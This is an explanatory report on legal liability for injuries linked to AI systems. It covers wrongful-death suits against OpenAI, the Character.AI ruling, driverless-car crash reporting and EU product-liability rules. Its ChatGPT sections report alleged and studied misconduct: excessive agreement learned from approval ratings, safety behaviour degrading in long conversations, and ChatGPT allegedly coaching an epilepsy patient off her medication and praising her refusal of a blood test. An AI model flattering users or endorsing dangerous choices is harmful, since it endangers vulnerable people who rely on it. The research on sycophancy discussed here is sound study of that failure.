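In a November 2025 filing, OpenAI denied that it had caused Adam's death. It said he had shown serious risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, well before he used ChatGPT, and had told the chatbot that people he turned to for help had ignored him. It also said ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help from crisis services or people he trusted. Its terms required parental consent for users under 18, and prohibited using ChatGPT for self-harm or getting around its safeguards. OpenAI argued that, if the death had any one cause, it was at least partly Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use", according to the filing as quoted in Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*.

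The hundred prompts are compatible with the family's account. Suppose a safeguard works on 99.5% of risky messages and each failure is independent. Over 377 such messages, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − 0.995³⁷⁷ ≈ 85%.

We therefore learn little about the worst reply from a long list of good ones. The number of referrals also shows that they weren't working. A school counsellor who kept making the same referral without result would have called the parents long before the hundredth time.

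### From one lawsuit to dozens

In February 2026 a California judge placed the Raine case and 11 others under joint management in San Francisco. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) records that OpenAI supported the move and Adam's parents opposed it. The order paused every case until a new judge took over. Adam's parents had sued first, so the delay may explain their objection.

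The petition for coordination blames a combination of design choices: a memory that stored intimate details, human-like mannerisms, excessive agreement, prompts to keep talking, and constant availability. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, notes that Adam and 17-year-old Amaurie Lacey were the only minors in the original group, and that four of the suits accuse OpenAI of breaking California's law against deliberately aiding a suicide.

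By July there were about two dozen suits, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). In August, Judge Ethan Schulman appointed a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side. OpenAI's liability was still undecided in December 2026.

Many of the suits concern GPT-4o, the model Adam used, which OpenAI introduced in May 2024 and retired from ChatGPT in February 2026.

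### How training for approval rewards agreement

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then adjust it using judgments of which replies are better. Those judgments can come from paid raters or from users who click a thumbs-up. If people slightly prefer to hear that they are right, the adjustment can give the model a strong tendency to agree with users.

Suppose people choose an agreeable reply over a frank one 60% of the time, and the model was originally equally likely to give either. Under a standard method, the odds after training are

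(0.6/0.4)ᵏ,

where *k* measures how hard the training pushes towards the preferred reply. At *k* = 10, a common setting, the odds are about 58 to 1. The model now gives the agreeable reply 98% of the time, although four people in ten preferred the frank one.

OpenAI described a real case of this in two posts about an update to GPT-4o. The update, which it finished releasing on 25 April 2025, flattered users so heavily that the company began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. A new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the main signal, which had kept flattery in check. OpenAI released the update even though some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The numerical tests and user trials had looked good, and none of the release checks tested for excessive agreement.

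Adam died two weeks before that update, so it can't have affected him. The rollback restored an earlier version of GPT-4o, which the plaintiffs also call too agreeable. OpenAI's account is good evidence that training on approval can produce this fault, but it doesn't show how bad the fault was in the version he used.

The *Science* study of how readily chatbots side with their users also tested the effect on people. Its 2025 preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* by Cheng and colleagues, reports two experiments with 1,604 participants. In one, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either flattered them or did not. Those who got the flattering version were more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also trusted it more and rated its answers more highly, so a company that trains on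 ratings would reward the more harmful version. The experiments dealt with ordinary quarrels, and a suicidal teenager may react quite differently.

### Long conversations and memory

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI said ChatGPT's safeguards work best in short exchanges and can become less reliable in long ones, where "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, it said, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a helpline when a user first mentions suicide, but after many messages give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

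The model generates each reply by continuing the conversation, including its own earlier messages, using as much of the text as it can hold. After several hundred messages in an intimate tone, it is more likely to continue in that tone than to give an abrupt warning. Developers can counter this by training on long conversations, but these can develop in far more ways than short ones.

In *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn, Free-form Conversations*, Hong and colleagues (2025) put pressure on 17 models over several turns and recorded how soon each one abandoned its position. Training to follow human preferences made models give in more readily, while larger models and those trained to reason held out better. In *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), Au Yeung and colleagues tested situations closer to those in the lawsuits, though their conversations were very short compared with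 Adam's months of use. They ran eight models through 16 scripted conversations of 12 turns each, in which a simulated user became increasingly delusional. The models offered a safety intervention in only about a third of the turns that called for one, and offered none in 51 of the 128 conversations.

Memory carries the problem from one conversation to the next. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain et al., 2025) tested models with and without context from two weeks of real chatbot use by 38 people. A stored profile of the user had the largest effect, and raised one model's rate of excessive agreement by 45%. After the April rollback, OpenAI had said that memory sometimes made flattery worse, but that it had no evidence of a general effect. ChatGPT could save selected facts about a user while Adam was using it, but OpenAI did not announce a much broader memory, which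 drew on all past chats, until 10 April 2025, the day before he died.

Evidence that these features create attachment is weaker. Researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over four weeks, and randomly assigned them to different kinds of voice and conversation. At the end, those who had used it most were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. But participants chose how long to talk, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use.

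### A million users in crisis every week

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The same share showed unusually strong emotional attachment to the chatbot, and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, 0.15% is 1.2 million people and 0.07% is 560,000.

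These figures come from OpenAI's own software, and even a small error rate can distort them greatly because what it detects is so rare. If the software wrongly flagged one user in 1,000, 800,000 of the 1.2 million would be mistakes. It would also miss people who never mention their plans.

Even perfect figures would not show that ChatGPT caused anyone's crisis, because people who are already suicidal also use it, and some turn to it for that reason. If its users died by suicide at the world average of about 9 per 100,000 a year, there would be

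800,000,000 × 9/100,000 = 72,000

deaths a year among them, even if ChatGPT had no effect at all. Many of those people would leave behind troubling conversations. If the chatbot raised the risk by 1%, it would cause about 700 extra deaths a year, and if it lowered the risk by 1%, it would prevent as many. Nobody could tell these possibilities apart by counting lawsuits, since families have no reason to sue over a death that did not happen.

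The figures do show that OpenAI knows it has a very large number of vulnerable users. That matters legally because a company has to design for uses it can foresee.

### Bowen Wan and specific medical advice

Adam's parents say that months of conversation with ChatGPT changed his state of mind. The suit over Bowen Wan, the Seattle engineer with epilepsy, alleges a more direct cause of injury. Her parents say that ChatGPT gave her specific instructions for stopping a drug, and that she followed them.

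After Amazon told Wan it would eliminate her position, she feared that her anti-seizure medicine was affecting her speech in job interviews. In January 2026 she asked ChatGPT about reducing the dose. The chatbot first recommended medical supervision but then allegedly drew up a 25-day plan to stop completely, according to IBTimes UK's *Woman, 31, Tragically Passes After ChatGPT Allegedly Assures Her*. According to the complaint, ChatGPT praised her for refusing a blood test that could have revealed the falling drug level, and attributed her confusion and lost time to her brain adjusting. When she reported a seizure on 9 February, it allegedly encouraged her to continue. She died on or about 12 February.

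Rai reports in *Chinese parents sue OpenAI over daughter's death linked to ChatGPT advice* that The New York Times reviewed more than 270,000 messages between Wan and ChatGPT and found that she had raised concerns about the reduction at least 158 times. Each was an opportunity for ChatGPT to send her back to her neurologist, Nicholas Poolos, who told the newspaper he would never have recommended stopping a medicine that was controlling her seizures.

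The medical link is also easier to examine than in a suicide. A test after Wan's death found the drug at about a fifth of the lowest level that normally works. The medical examiner recorded the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, which kills roughly one in 1,000 adults with the condition each year, or about one in 12,000 each month. Uncontrolled seizures raise the risk. Wan's epilepsy was severe, so her risk was probably higher than average, but a death within days of the last dose is still strong circumstantial evidence that stopping the drug contributed. ChatGPT's influence on her decision is harder to judge, because she was already worried about the drug when she asked.

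OpenAI's Model Spec, its public rulebook for how its models should behave, treats the ban on reproducing copyrighted text as a firm rule that users cannot override. Its guidance on regulated medical advice has less authority. The parents of an epilepsy patient who died argue that OpenAI therefore knew how to build the necessary barrier and used it to protect copyright, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. The Raines make much the same argument.

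A complete ban on medical advice would also block useful help. About a quarter of ChatGPT's weekly users ask it about health care, according to EMARKETER's *New ChatGPT medical advice lawsuit tests limits of AI health disclaimers*, and many of them presumably want a test result explained or help preparing for an appointment. A narrower rule against writing a schedule for stopping a prescription drug without a doctor would have covered Wan's case without affecting most of those users. It is also specific enough for an engineer to test, unlike a rule about being a healthy influence on a lonely teenager.

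OpenAI said that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care, though it can help people understand health information and prepare for appointments. It also said that the older model Wan used is no longer available. This is correct, but OpenAI removed that model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT only on 13 February, a day after her estimated death.

### Mathias Habib and the newer models

OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts on an October 2025 update to GPT-5, according to Daily Journal. In test conversations about suicide and self-harm, OpenAI judged that the updated model behaved as intended 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous version. The company chose and scored the tests itself. Because the conversations were deliberately hard, the remaining 9% isn't the failure rate in ordinary use.

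The case of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died by suicide on 22 April 2026, may test those improvements. For nearly three years he had used ChatGPT only occasionally, for homework and hobbies. In January he began asking about Stoicism, and his family alleges that over the next three months the chatbot led him towards nihilism and presented suicide in a harmful way, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). On 30 March he asked it directly about ending his life. OpenAI had removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT by then, so he was probably using a newer model.

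His parents say he had no history of mental illness, and that a police investigation found no family conflict and named prolonged exposure to personalised philosophical discussions with an AI as a contributing factor. So far the public has only the family's description of the police report. If the report supports them, it would be a rare finding from outside the lawsuit. His father told KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* that "eudaimonia", the Greek idea of a good life, and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. This shows what he and the AI discussed, but doesn't establish that the discussions harmed him, since many teenagers read philosophers such as Nietzsche without coming to harm.

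### Why the cause is harder to establish than in a crash

When Uber's car killed Elaine Herzberg, the NTSB obtained the vehicle's data and published its findings. No such body examines deaths after chatbot use. A coroner or medical examiner decides how a person died, not whether a conversation contributed. ChatGPT also does not go through the FDA clearance that applies to devices like TruDi, so the agency's injury reports are little help. Lawyers and reporters investigate instead, but lawyers represent their clients and reporters depend on what families choose to share.

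The evidence is private too. A family may be able to open the user's account, but OpenAI holds the moderation scores, the hidden instructions that accompanied each message and the exact version of the model. The plaintiffs can demand these in court but may have to keep them confidential. OpenAI also has good reason not to publish a dead teenager's conversations to defend itself.

Even complete records would not establish whether better replies from ChatGPT would have prevented Adam's death. In the Tempe case, Volvo could simulate the crash with its own automatic braking switched on and see whether the car missed Herzberg. An expert could similarly send Adam's messages to the original GPT-4o a thousand times, count the harmful replies, and repeat the test with a safer version. That would help to show whether the design was defective, but it could not simulate how Adam would have responded.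 Depression, medication, trouble at school and isolation can all contribute to a suicide, and a chatbot could be one of several causes without being the decisive one.

Homeland Security News Wire's *Can an AI Chatbot Be Held Liable in Cases of Death?* quotes John Wihbey, a media professor at Northeastern University, who doubts that the suits will transform the AI industry the way settlements transformed the tobacco industry, because it is hard to prove how a technology harmed a particular person. Researchers established that smoking causes cancer by comparing large groups of people, and lawyers then used that result in individual cases, but chatbot plaintiffs have no comparable result yet.

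OpenAI could help produce one. Companies often release new versions to randomly chosen users first, so OpenAI could check whether signs of crisis became more or less common among people who received a more agreeable model. It could also compare GPT-4o's heaviest users before and after they lost access to the retired model. Outside researchers would need to set the measures in advance and see all the results, including any that embarrassed the company.

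Separate harms also need separate proof. In 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker in Connecticut, killed his mother and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT had reinforced his delusions. The two estates sued separately. In April 2026 a federal judge let the case from Soelberg's estate continue alongside his mother's, partly because whether GPT-4o caused her death is not necessarily the same question as whether it caused his suicide, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

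### Misuse, products and free speech

American courts can hold a manufacturer liable even if its product was not the only cause of an injury. The Florida jury that found Tesla a third responsible for the Key Largo crash blamed the driver for the rest. In California, misuse generally defeats a product-liability claim only if the manufacturer could not reasonably have foreseen it. This weakens OpenAI's misuse defence, because the company counts a million users a week with signs of suicidal planning and can hardly call such use unforeseeable. Its terms of use may not help much, since California lets minors cancel most contracts. OpenAI's argument about Adam's earlier risk factors is stronger, because it concerns whether he would have died anyway.

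Strict product liability does not usually apply to services or ideas. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that OpenAI has described ChatGPT in the coordinated cases as a "software based service". If the court agrees, the plaintiffs could lose their strict-liability claims and have to rely on negligence, which requires proof that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care.

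The best-known ruling on both questions comes from a case against Character.AI, which lets users talk to invented characters. Megan Garcia sued the company and Google in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. Character.AI argued that her claims were barred by the First Amendment, which protects free speech, and resembled those in earlier failed suits over music, films and video games. *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) reproduces the argument.

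In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the case to proceed. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned defects in its design rather than the ideas it expressed. She also said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. The title of *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* (2025) slightly overstates the ruling, because she left the speech question open.

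Her distinction works better for some features than for others. An age check, a time limit or an alert to parents is plainly part of the design, and a court could require it without regulating any opinion. Excessive agreement is harder to classify, because the defect is visible only in what the chatbot wrote. A broad rule against harmful replies could also make companies block frank discussions of suicide in novels, history or philosophy. But unlike a novel, a chatbot writes a new reply to a particular person, who may just have told it that he is in danger. Even if the output is speech, the law may still restrict it. Mary Anne Franks, a law professor at George Washington University, points out in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* that the law leaves some speech unprotected, and that some states make it a crime to tell someone to commit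 suicide.

Companies may also invoke Section 230, a federal law that shields websites from liability for what other people post. The law fits chatbots poorly because the company's own model writes the replies. Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) notes that many of the early chatbot cases do not depend on Section 230.

In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in several other states, on terms they did not disclose. No appeals court will therefore decide these questions in her case, and the early ruling by one judge does not bind other courts. *The Psychiatrist’s Preview of Legal Cases Against Big AI* (Frances, 2026) notes that Character.AI had already stopped minors from holding open-ended chats in November 2025.

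### Chatbots that helped people in distress

There is also evidence that a carefully designed chatbot can reduce distress. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz et al., 2025) reports a trial of Therabot, a chatbot built by researchers at Dartmouth College, with 210 adults who had depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Half the participants used Therabot for four weeks while the rest waited. Among those who used it, symptoms of depression fell by an average of 51% in participants with depression, and anxiety symptoms fell by 31% in those with anxiety. Both reductions were significantly larger than in the waiting group.

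Therabot differed from ChatGPT in that experts wrote its training conversations, and staff monitored what it told participants and could step in. People on a waiting list also know that they are not being treated, which can make a treatment look more effective than it is.

Evidence on commercial companion chatbots is more limited. Maples and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, and 30 said, without being asked, that the app had stopped them from attempting suicide. Nobody can verify those reports or know what Adam would have done without ChatGPT. Still, the reports are a reason not to assume that switching chatbots off whenever someone mentions suicide would save lives. Some users have nobody else they are willing to tell, and an abrupt refusal could leave them worse off.

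### Safeguards and laws in force

OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025. A parent who links accounts with a teenager can set quiet hours, turn off memory and receive an alert if the company detects signs of acute distress. The alerts address what the Raines say was missing, but they only work for families who set them up. In January 2026 OpenAI began estimating users' ages from their behaviour so it could apply restrictions for minors to people who had not given their real age. In the United States, ChatGPT directs people who express suicidal thoughts to 988, a crisis line that anyone can call or text.

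California's law on companion chatbots took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers systems that can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations, which arguably includes ChatGPT. Operators must have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service. At least every three hours, they must also remind users they know to be minors that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. People injured by a violation can sue. New York has had similar rules since November 2025. Another California law bars AI systems from implying that they hold a medical licence. A third bars defendants from arguing that the AI acted on its own.

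OpenAI says ChatGPT referred Adam to help more than 100 times, so a referral requirement alone would probably have changed little for him. A requirement to involve a person when referrals repeatedly fail would go further, but it would also mean more surveillance of private conversations and more false alarms. Some teenagers would stop confiding in the chatbot if they knew it might contact their parents.

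State governments are also using older consumer-protection laws. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the eight states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims that its products were safe. Their case depends largely on what OpenAI told the public and what it knew at the time, so they may be able to win without proving why any particular user died.

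## How many people are injured, and who pays

Nobody knows how many people AI systems have injured. No government or research body publishes a total that covers cars, medical devices and chatbots. The partial counts use different rules about what to include, so adding them would give a meaningless figure.

### What NHTSA counts

Road crashes have the most organised count. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* requires the companies it names to report certain crashes if the automation was on at any time within 30 seconds of the crash. A crash involving an automated driving system must be reported if it killed someone, sent someone to hospital, hit a pedestrian or cyclist, set off an airbag, required a tow or did enough property damage. For driver assistance, a tow or property damage alone doesn't make a crash reportable. The figures will probably miss minor injuries treated later,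 such as a Tesla passenger's sore neck that she sees her doctor about the next morning.

In a presentation for NHTSA, *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*, Wiacek (2026) counted 1,493 separate crashes involving automated driving systems between July 2021 and June 2025, but did not report how many people were hurt. In about 60% of the crashes with the system engaged, the automated car was standing still. NHTSA's first release on driver assistance, in June 2022, covered 392 crashes over about ten months, with six deaths and five serious injuries. NHTSA described those data at the time as "not comprehensive", and they are now long out of date.

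Journalists have published some newer figures. The Los Angeles Times article *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) found 186 reported Waymo crashes in Los Angeles County between January and early October. About 15% of them, or roughly 28 crashes, caused possible injuries, and fewer than 1% caused a suspected serious injury. It also describes fatal crashes involving Waymo cars in San Francisco, Arizona and Dallas, none of which appeared to be Waymo's fault. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) identified three further deadly crashes from federal filings that list Autopilot or FSD as engaged.

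These data include crashes that the automation did not cause. In Miami Beach in July 2026, a car making a U-turn hit a cyclist, and the bicycle flew into a Waymo that had already stopped. Waymo had to report the crash because the cyclist went to hospital with serious injuries, according to The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*. The broad rule is sensible because NHTSA doesn't have to rely on a company's opinion about blame, but it makes the raw count useless as a tally of people injured by driverless cars.

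Other crashes are counted late or not at all. A company only has to report crashes it learns about, and many privately owned cars don't send crash data to their makers. Consumer Reports (2026), a product-testing consumer organisation, cites the NTSB's investigation of two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise. Ford learned of one from a social media post two weeks later, and of the other when investigators contacted it after a month. Companies with better data links may report more crashes because they know about more of them. Companies can also revise their reports. *Tesla Robotaxis Crashing Vastly More Often Than Human Drivers* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Tesla first filed a July 2025 robotaxi crash as property damage only, then revised it about five months later to a minor injury with hospitalisation.

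### Devices, chatbots and public collections

The FDA requires manufacturers to report when they learn that a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could do so if it happened again. Hospitals have reporting duties too, and doctors and patients can report voluntarily. The agency receives more than two million device reports a year but publishes no total for injuries caused by AI. Researchers have to search for particular products, as Reuters did to find at least 100 reports on TruDi.

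Chatbots have no equivalent system. From July 2027, California will require operators of companion chatbots to report each year how often they referred users to a crisis service. Adam Raine's conversations might have added 100 referrals to that total, which would not have included his death.

Two public collections cover all kinds of AI. Editors of the AI Incident Database gather news reports of alleged harms and near misses, and group the articles about each event into one entry. Erin Ralph's stroke is number 1436, but the entries also include faked videos and biased software, so their number is a poor measure of bodily injury. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, uses software to find and classify news events. It separates incidents, in which harm occurred, from hazards, in which it plausibly could have. Both collections depend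 on the press, which is more likely to cover a lawsuit in California than a missed diagnosis in a rural clinic. Their counts may rise because more people are injured or because news editors become more interested in the subject.

### One number of crashes, three different trends

Waymo's reported crashes in California rose from 304 in 2024 to about 590 in 2025. Whether its cars became more dangerous depends on how far they drove. Suppose they covered 30 million miles in the state in 2024, which gives about 10.1 crashes per million miles. This table shows what 590 crashes would mean for three possible mileages in 2025, all invented:

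| Miles in 2025 | Crashes per million miles | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 million | 14.8 | Up 46% |
| 58 million | 10.2 | Almost none |
| 90 million | 6.6 | Down 35% |

The Los Angeles Times reports that the crash rate fell from about 57 per million miles in 2023 to fewer than six in 2026. Some of that fall may come from a rule change in June 2025, when NHTSA set a minimum amount of damage for reporting minor crashes involving automated driving systems. If the new rule removed half of the reports, the comparable rate in 2026 would be about 12, still a large improvement.

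Companies don't have to tell NHTSA how many miles they drive. IIHS (2026), the insurers' road safety institute, has asked the agency to require monthly mileage by location. Its own study had to discard 25% of the separate records, because the crash wasn't on a public road, a person was driving, or there had been no crash. Of the rest, 78% were milder than the crashes people typically report to police. That leaves

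0.75 × 0.22 = 0.165,

or about one record in six, for a comparison with human drivers.

Robotaxi crash rates can look alarming when they include collisions too mild for a police report. Landymore repeats an estimate by Electrek that Tesla's robotaxis had 14 crashes in 800,000 miles, or one every 57,000 miles, while Tesla says an average American has a minor collision every 229,000 miles. The 14 crashes included a collision with a bus while the robotaxi was stationary and two cases of reversing into a pole or tree. If 78% of the 14 were too mild for a police report, about three would remain, or one every 260,000 miles. Three crashes are too few to show whether the cars drive better or worse than people.

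### Following the money after an injury

In a hypothetical case, a car with its driver assistance on hits a warehouse worker who earns $50,000 a year, breaking her pelvis and injuring her head. Treatment costs $200,000, and her health insurance pays all but $8,000. She misses 18 months of work and loses $75,000. Her husband halves his hours for a year to care for her, which costs another $20,000. In total, the household is $103,000 worse off.

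Three years later the carmaker settles for $300,000. Her lawyer takes a third, expert witnesses cost $20,000, and the health insurer, which can often reclaim what it spent from a settlement, accepts $90,000. She keeps

$300,000 − $100,000 − $20,000 − $90,000 = $90,000.

The settlement was larger than everyone's combined losses, but her household is still $13,000 short and has nothing to compensate for her pain or for the work she can no longer do. The household also had to live on savings or credit for three years.

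Real cases have taken anywhere from days to more than six years. Uber settled with members of Elaine Herzberg's family within days. Cruise reportedly agreed to pay the woman it had dragged between $8 million and $12 million, about seven months after the crash. Megan Garcia and Character.AI settled about 15 months after she sued. The Key Largo plaintiffs waited more than six years for their verdict, and Tesla was still appealing in late 2026. Ralph had no ruling on her claim more than three and a half years after her stroke. Uber and Cruise had good reason to settle early because they owned the cars, had detailed records of the crashes and were under intense public pressure.

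Most people injured on the road never take a claim before a jury. NHTSA estimated that crashes in 2019 cost the United States $340 billion, and that people not directly involved bore about three quarters of it, largely through insurance premiums, taxes and traffic delays. Car insurance is compulsory almost everywhere in the country, so even a victim with a weak claim against a manufacturer can often claim on an insurance policy. The family of someone harmed by a chatbot has no comparable policy to claim on.

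### Why an unproven cause leaves the victim paying

Under civil law, a person who suffers a loss generally bears it unless they prove that someone else should pay. In a product liability case, they usually have to show that a defect more likely than not caused the injury.

Suppose 100 patients have the same injury after surgery. Faulty navigation software caused 40 of the injuries, but nobody can tell which 40. Each patient has a 40% chance of being one of them, so all 100 lose in court, and the manufacturer pays nothing to the 40 its software injured. If the software had caused 60 of the injuries, all 100 could win, including the 40 it did not injure. Better evidence about each patient would correct both mistakes, but the manufacturer often holds that evidence.

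Many such claims are never filed. A claim with a 40% chance of winning $200,000 is worth $80,000 on average, so a lawyer working for a third of the proceeds can expect about $27,000. If the lawyer must first pay engineers $100,000 to examine the software, the lawyer can expect to lose money. Questioning the company before suing would be cheaper, but the court refused Ralph's request to do that.

New Zealand avoids much of this problem by paying for accidental injuries from public funds and levies, regardless of fault. In exchange, injured people mostly give up the right to sue for compensation. They get money sooner, but manufacturers face less pressure to improve their products.

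### The European Union's new rules for software

The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, keeps the burden of proof on the claimant but makes it lighter. It replaces rules from 1985 and applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. Liability is strict, so a claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not that anyone was careless. Claimants can still sue for breach of contract or negligence under national law.

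Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) sets out the main changes. Software counts as a product however a company supplies it, including over the internet, and the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. Manufacturers usually have a defence if the defect arose after they sold the product, but they lose it if an update under their control caused the defect or if they failed to supply a necessary safety update. In Europe, this rule would cover a fault like the one Waymo introduced around school buses.

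Courts can order a company to disclose evidence once the claimant has made a plausible case, and can presume the product was defective if the company refuses. They can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, though the company can rebut that presumption. Many European courts previously had little power to order disclosure. American courts already allow extensive disclosure after a lawsuit begins, so the presumptions would be the bigger change for someone in Ralph's position.

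The directive covers medically recognised psychological injury, but chatbot cases could still be difficult. Information alone isn't a product, so a company could argue that the claimant is objecting only to what the text said. OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is a service looks weaker in Europe than in California, because the directive covers software supplied as a service. In most countries, a manufacturer can also escape liability if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. The maker of a neural network might try that defence if nobody had predicted the network's mistakes.

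A directive generally binds private companies only through national laws, and many countries were late in passing theirs. By late summer 2026, Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had passed their laws and 12 other countries had drafts, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Germany published its law on 27 October. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) says German courts will also be able to order third parties, such as a software supplier, to disclose evidence. In Sweden, a parliamentary committee backed a start date of 1 January 2027, three weeks after the deadline, according to Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026). Ireland said it would be on time but had not published a draft by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

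The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025. In October 2026, members of the European Parliament were divided over whether to bring such rules back, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Green member responded to concerns about innovation by saying, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative". Since 30 September, Italian courts have been able to presume causation in claims over AI, and injured people can claim directly from the liable party's insurer, according to Mondaq's *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework*. In Britain, the Law Commission is consulting on whether to treat software as a product, and expects to report in late 2027.

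### What companies pay, and whether they redesign

A recall can be cheap when the remedy is a software update. NHTSA opened an investigation into the driverless car company Avride in May 2026 after 16 crashes, one of which caused a minor injury. A safety monitor was in the driver's seat in every crash. The Machine Record shows that Avride recalled 223 vehicles on 20 August because they might change lanes without yielding, and that it was due to update them all by the end of the month. Suspending a service, as Cruise did, costs far more.

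Insurance spreads the cost of large claims. California requires companies that run driverless cars to show they can pay $5 million in damages, through insurance or otherwise. Chatbot makers have no such duty. Since January 2026, American insurers have had standard wording they can use to exclude generative AI from general liability policies. OpenAI could probably pay a large award without insurance, but a small developer might go bankrupt and leave the claimant with nothing.

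Whether liability leads to safer designs is less certain than lawyers on either side suggest. Some of the best evidence comes from light aircraft. In 1994 Congress barred most lawsuits against manufacturers over small planes more than 18 years old. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok found in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012) that accidents then became about 14% less likely, apparently because owners and pilots took more care. The designs of these old planes were already fixed, so the result is weak evidence about new ones. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo studied medical implants after lawsuits in the early 1990s had frightened the suppliers of their materials. They found that innovation in implants fell sharply, which supports business groups' claim that the Key Largo verdict is an innovation tax.

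For AI, the evidence that lawsuits lead to safer products is mostly timing. OpenAI and Character.AI both added protections for minors while families were suing them, but both also faced pressure from reporters and regulators, so the changes can't be attributed to the lawsuits alone. Tesla strengthened Autopilot's warnings in 2023 under pressure from NHTSA, well before the jury's verdict. A $243 million award probably influences the next design, but nobody has measured that effect.

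### The people harmed by waiting

The best argument against holding AI back is that people injure each other too. More than 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016, mostly after somebody's mistake, and doctors sometimes miss tumours. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to breast screening with or without AI support. The AI group had 29% more cancers detected, and radiologists had 44% fewer scans to read. Some of the extra tumours might never have caused harm, but for other women a delay in adopting the software could mean a later diagnosis.

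RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) quantified this argument for cars. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves compared two policies. In the early scenario, driverless cars go on sale in 2020, when they are 10% safer than the average human driver. They become about 90% safer by 2035 and account for 80% of miles after 40 years. In the late scenario, they go on sale in 2040, when they are nearly perfect, and reach the same share in 30 years. By 2070, the early policy has saved 1.1 million lives and the late one 580,000. Across 500 possible futures, early introduction always saved more lives in the long run, and in most cases in the short run too.

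These results depend on what goes into the model. In *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, Kalra and Groves (2017) stress that it does not predict how quickly people will adopt the cars or how quickly they will improve. The initial advantage contributes little. If cars that are 10% safer drove 5% of all miles, they would prevent

37,000 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 185

deaths a year, compared with about 1,700 if they were 90% safer. The case for starting early therefore rests on the assumption that wide use makes the cars improve faster. It also compares a start in 2020 with one in 2040, whereas a regulator is usually deciding whether to hold a product back for months or a few years. Kalra, whose husband had co-founded a driverless vehicle company, thought the right policy lay somewhere between the two. RAND said that neither he nor his companies influenced the work.

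Someone also has to show that a car is 10% safer. To have an even chance of showing this with 95% confidence from deaths alone, a fleet would need to drive about 20 billion miles, which would take nearly two centuries at Waymo's late-2025 pace. Injury data can show a difference sooner. Waymo reports no crashes with serious or fatal injuries in 67 million miles in Los Angeles, where it estimates that human drivers would have had 11 crashes with serious injuries over the same distance. If that benchmark is right, the difference is very unlikely to be due to luck. The argument against delay is now strong for Waymo, but its record doesn't show that other companies' cars are safer, and TruDi and ChatGPT have no comparable record.

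A company may still owe something to the people its system injures, even if the system is a proven improvement overall. Suppose a new driving system cuts deaths among car occupants from 100 to 50 but raises deaths among pedestrians from 10 to 20. It saves 40 lives overall, but it doubles the danger to pedestrians, who never chose to use it. Pedestrians could reasonably ask for a better design and for compensation without asking anyone to withdraw the cars.

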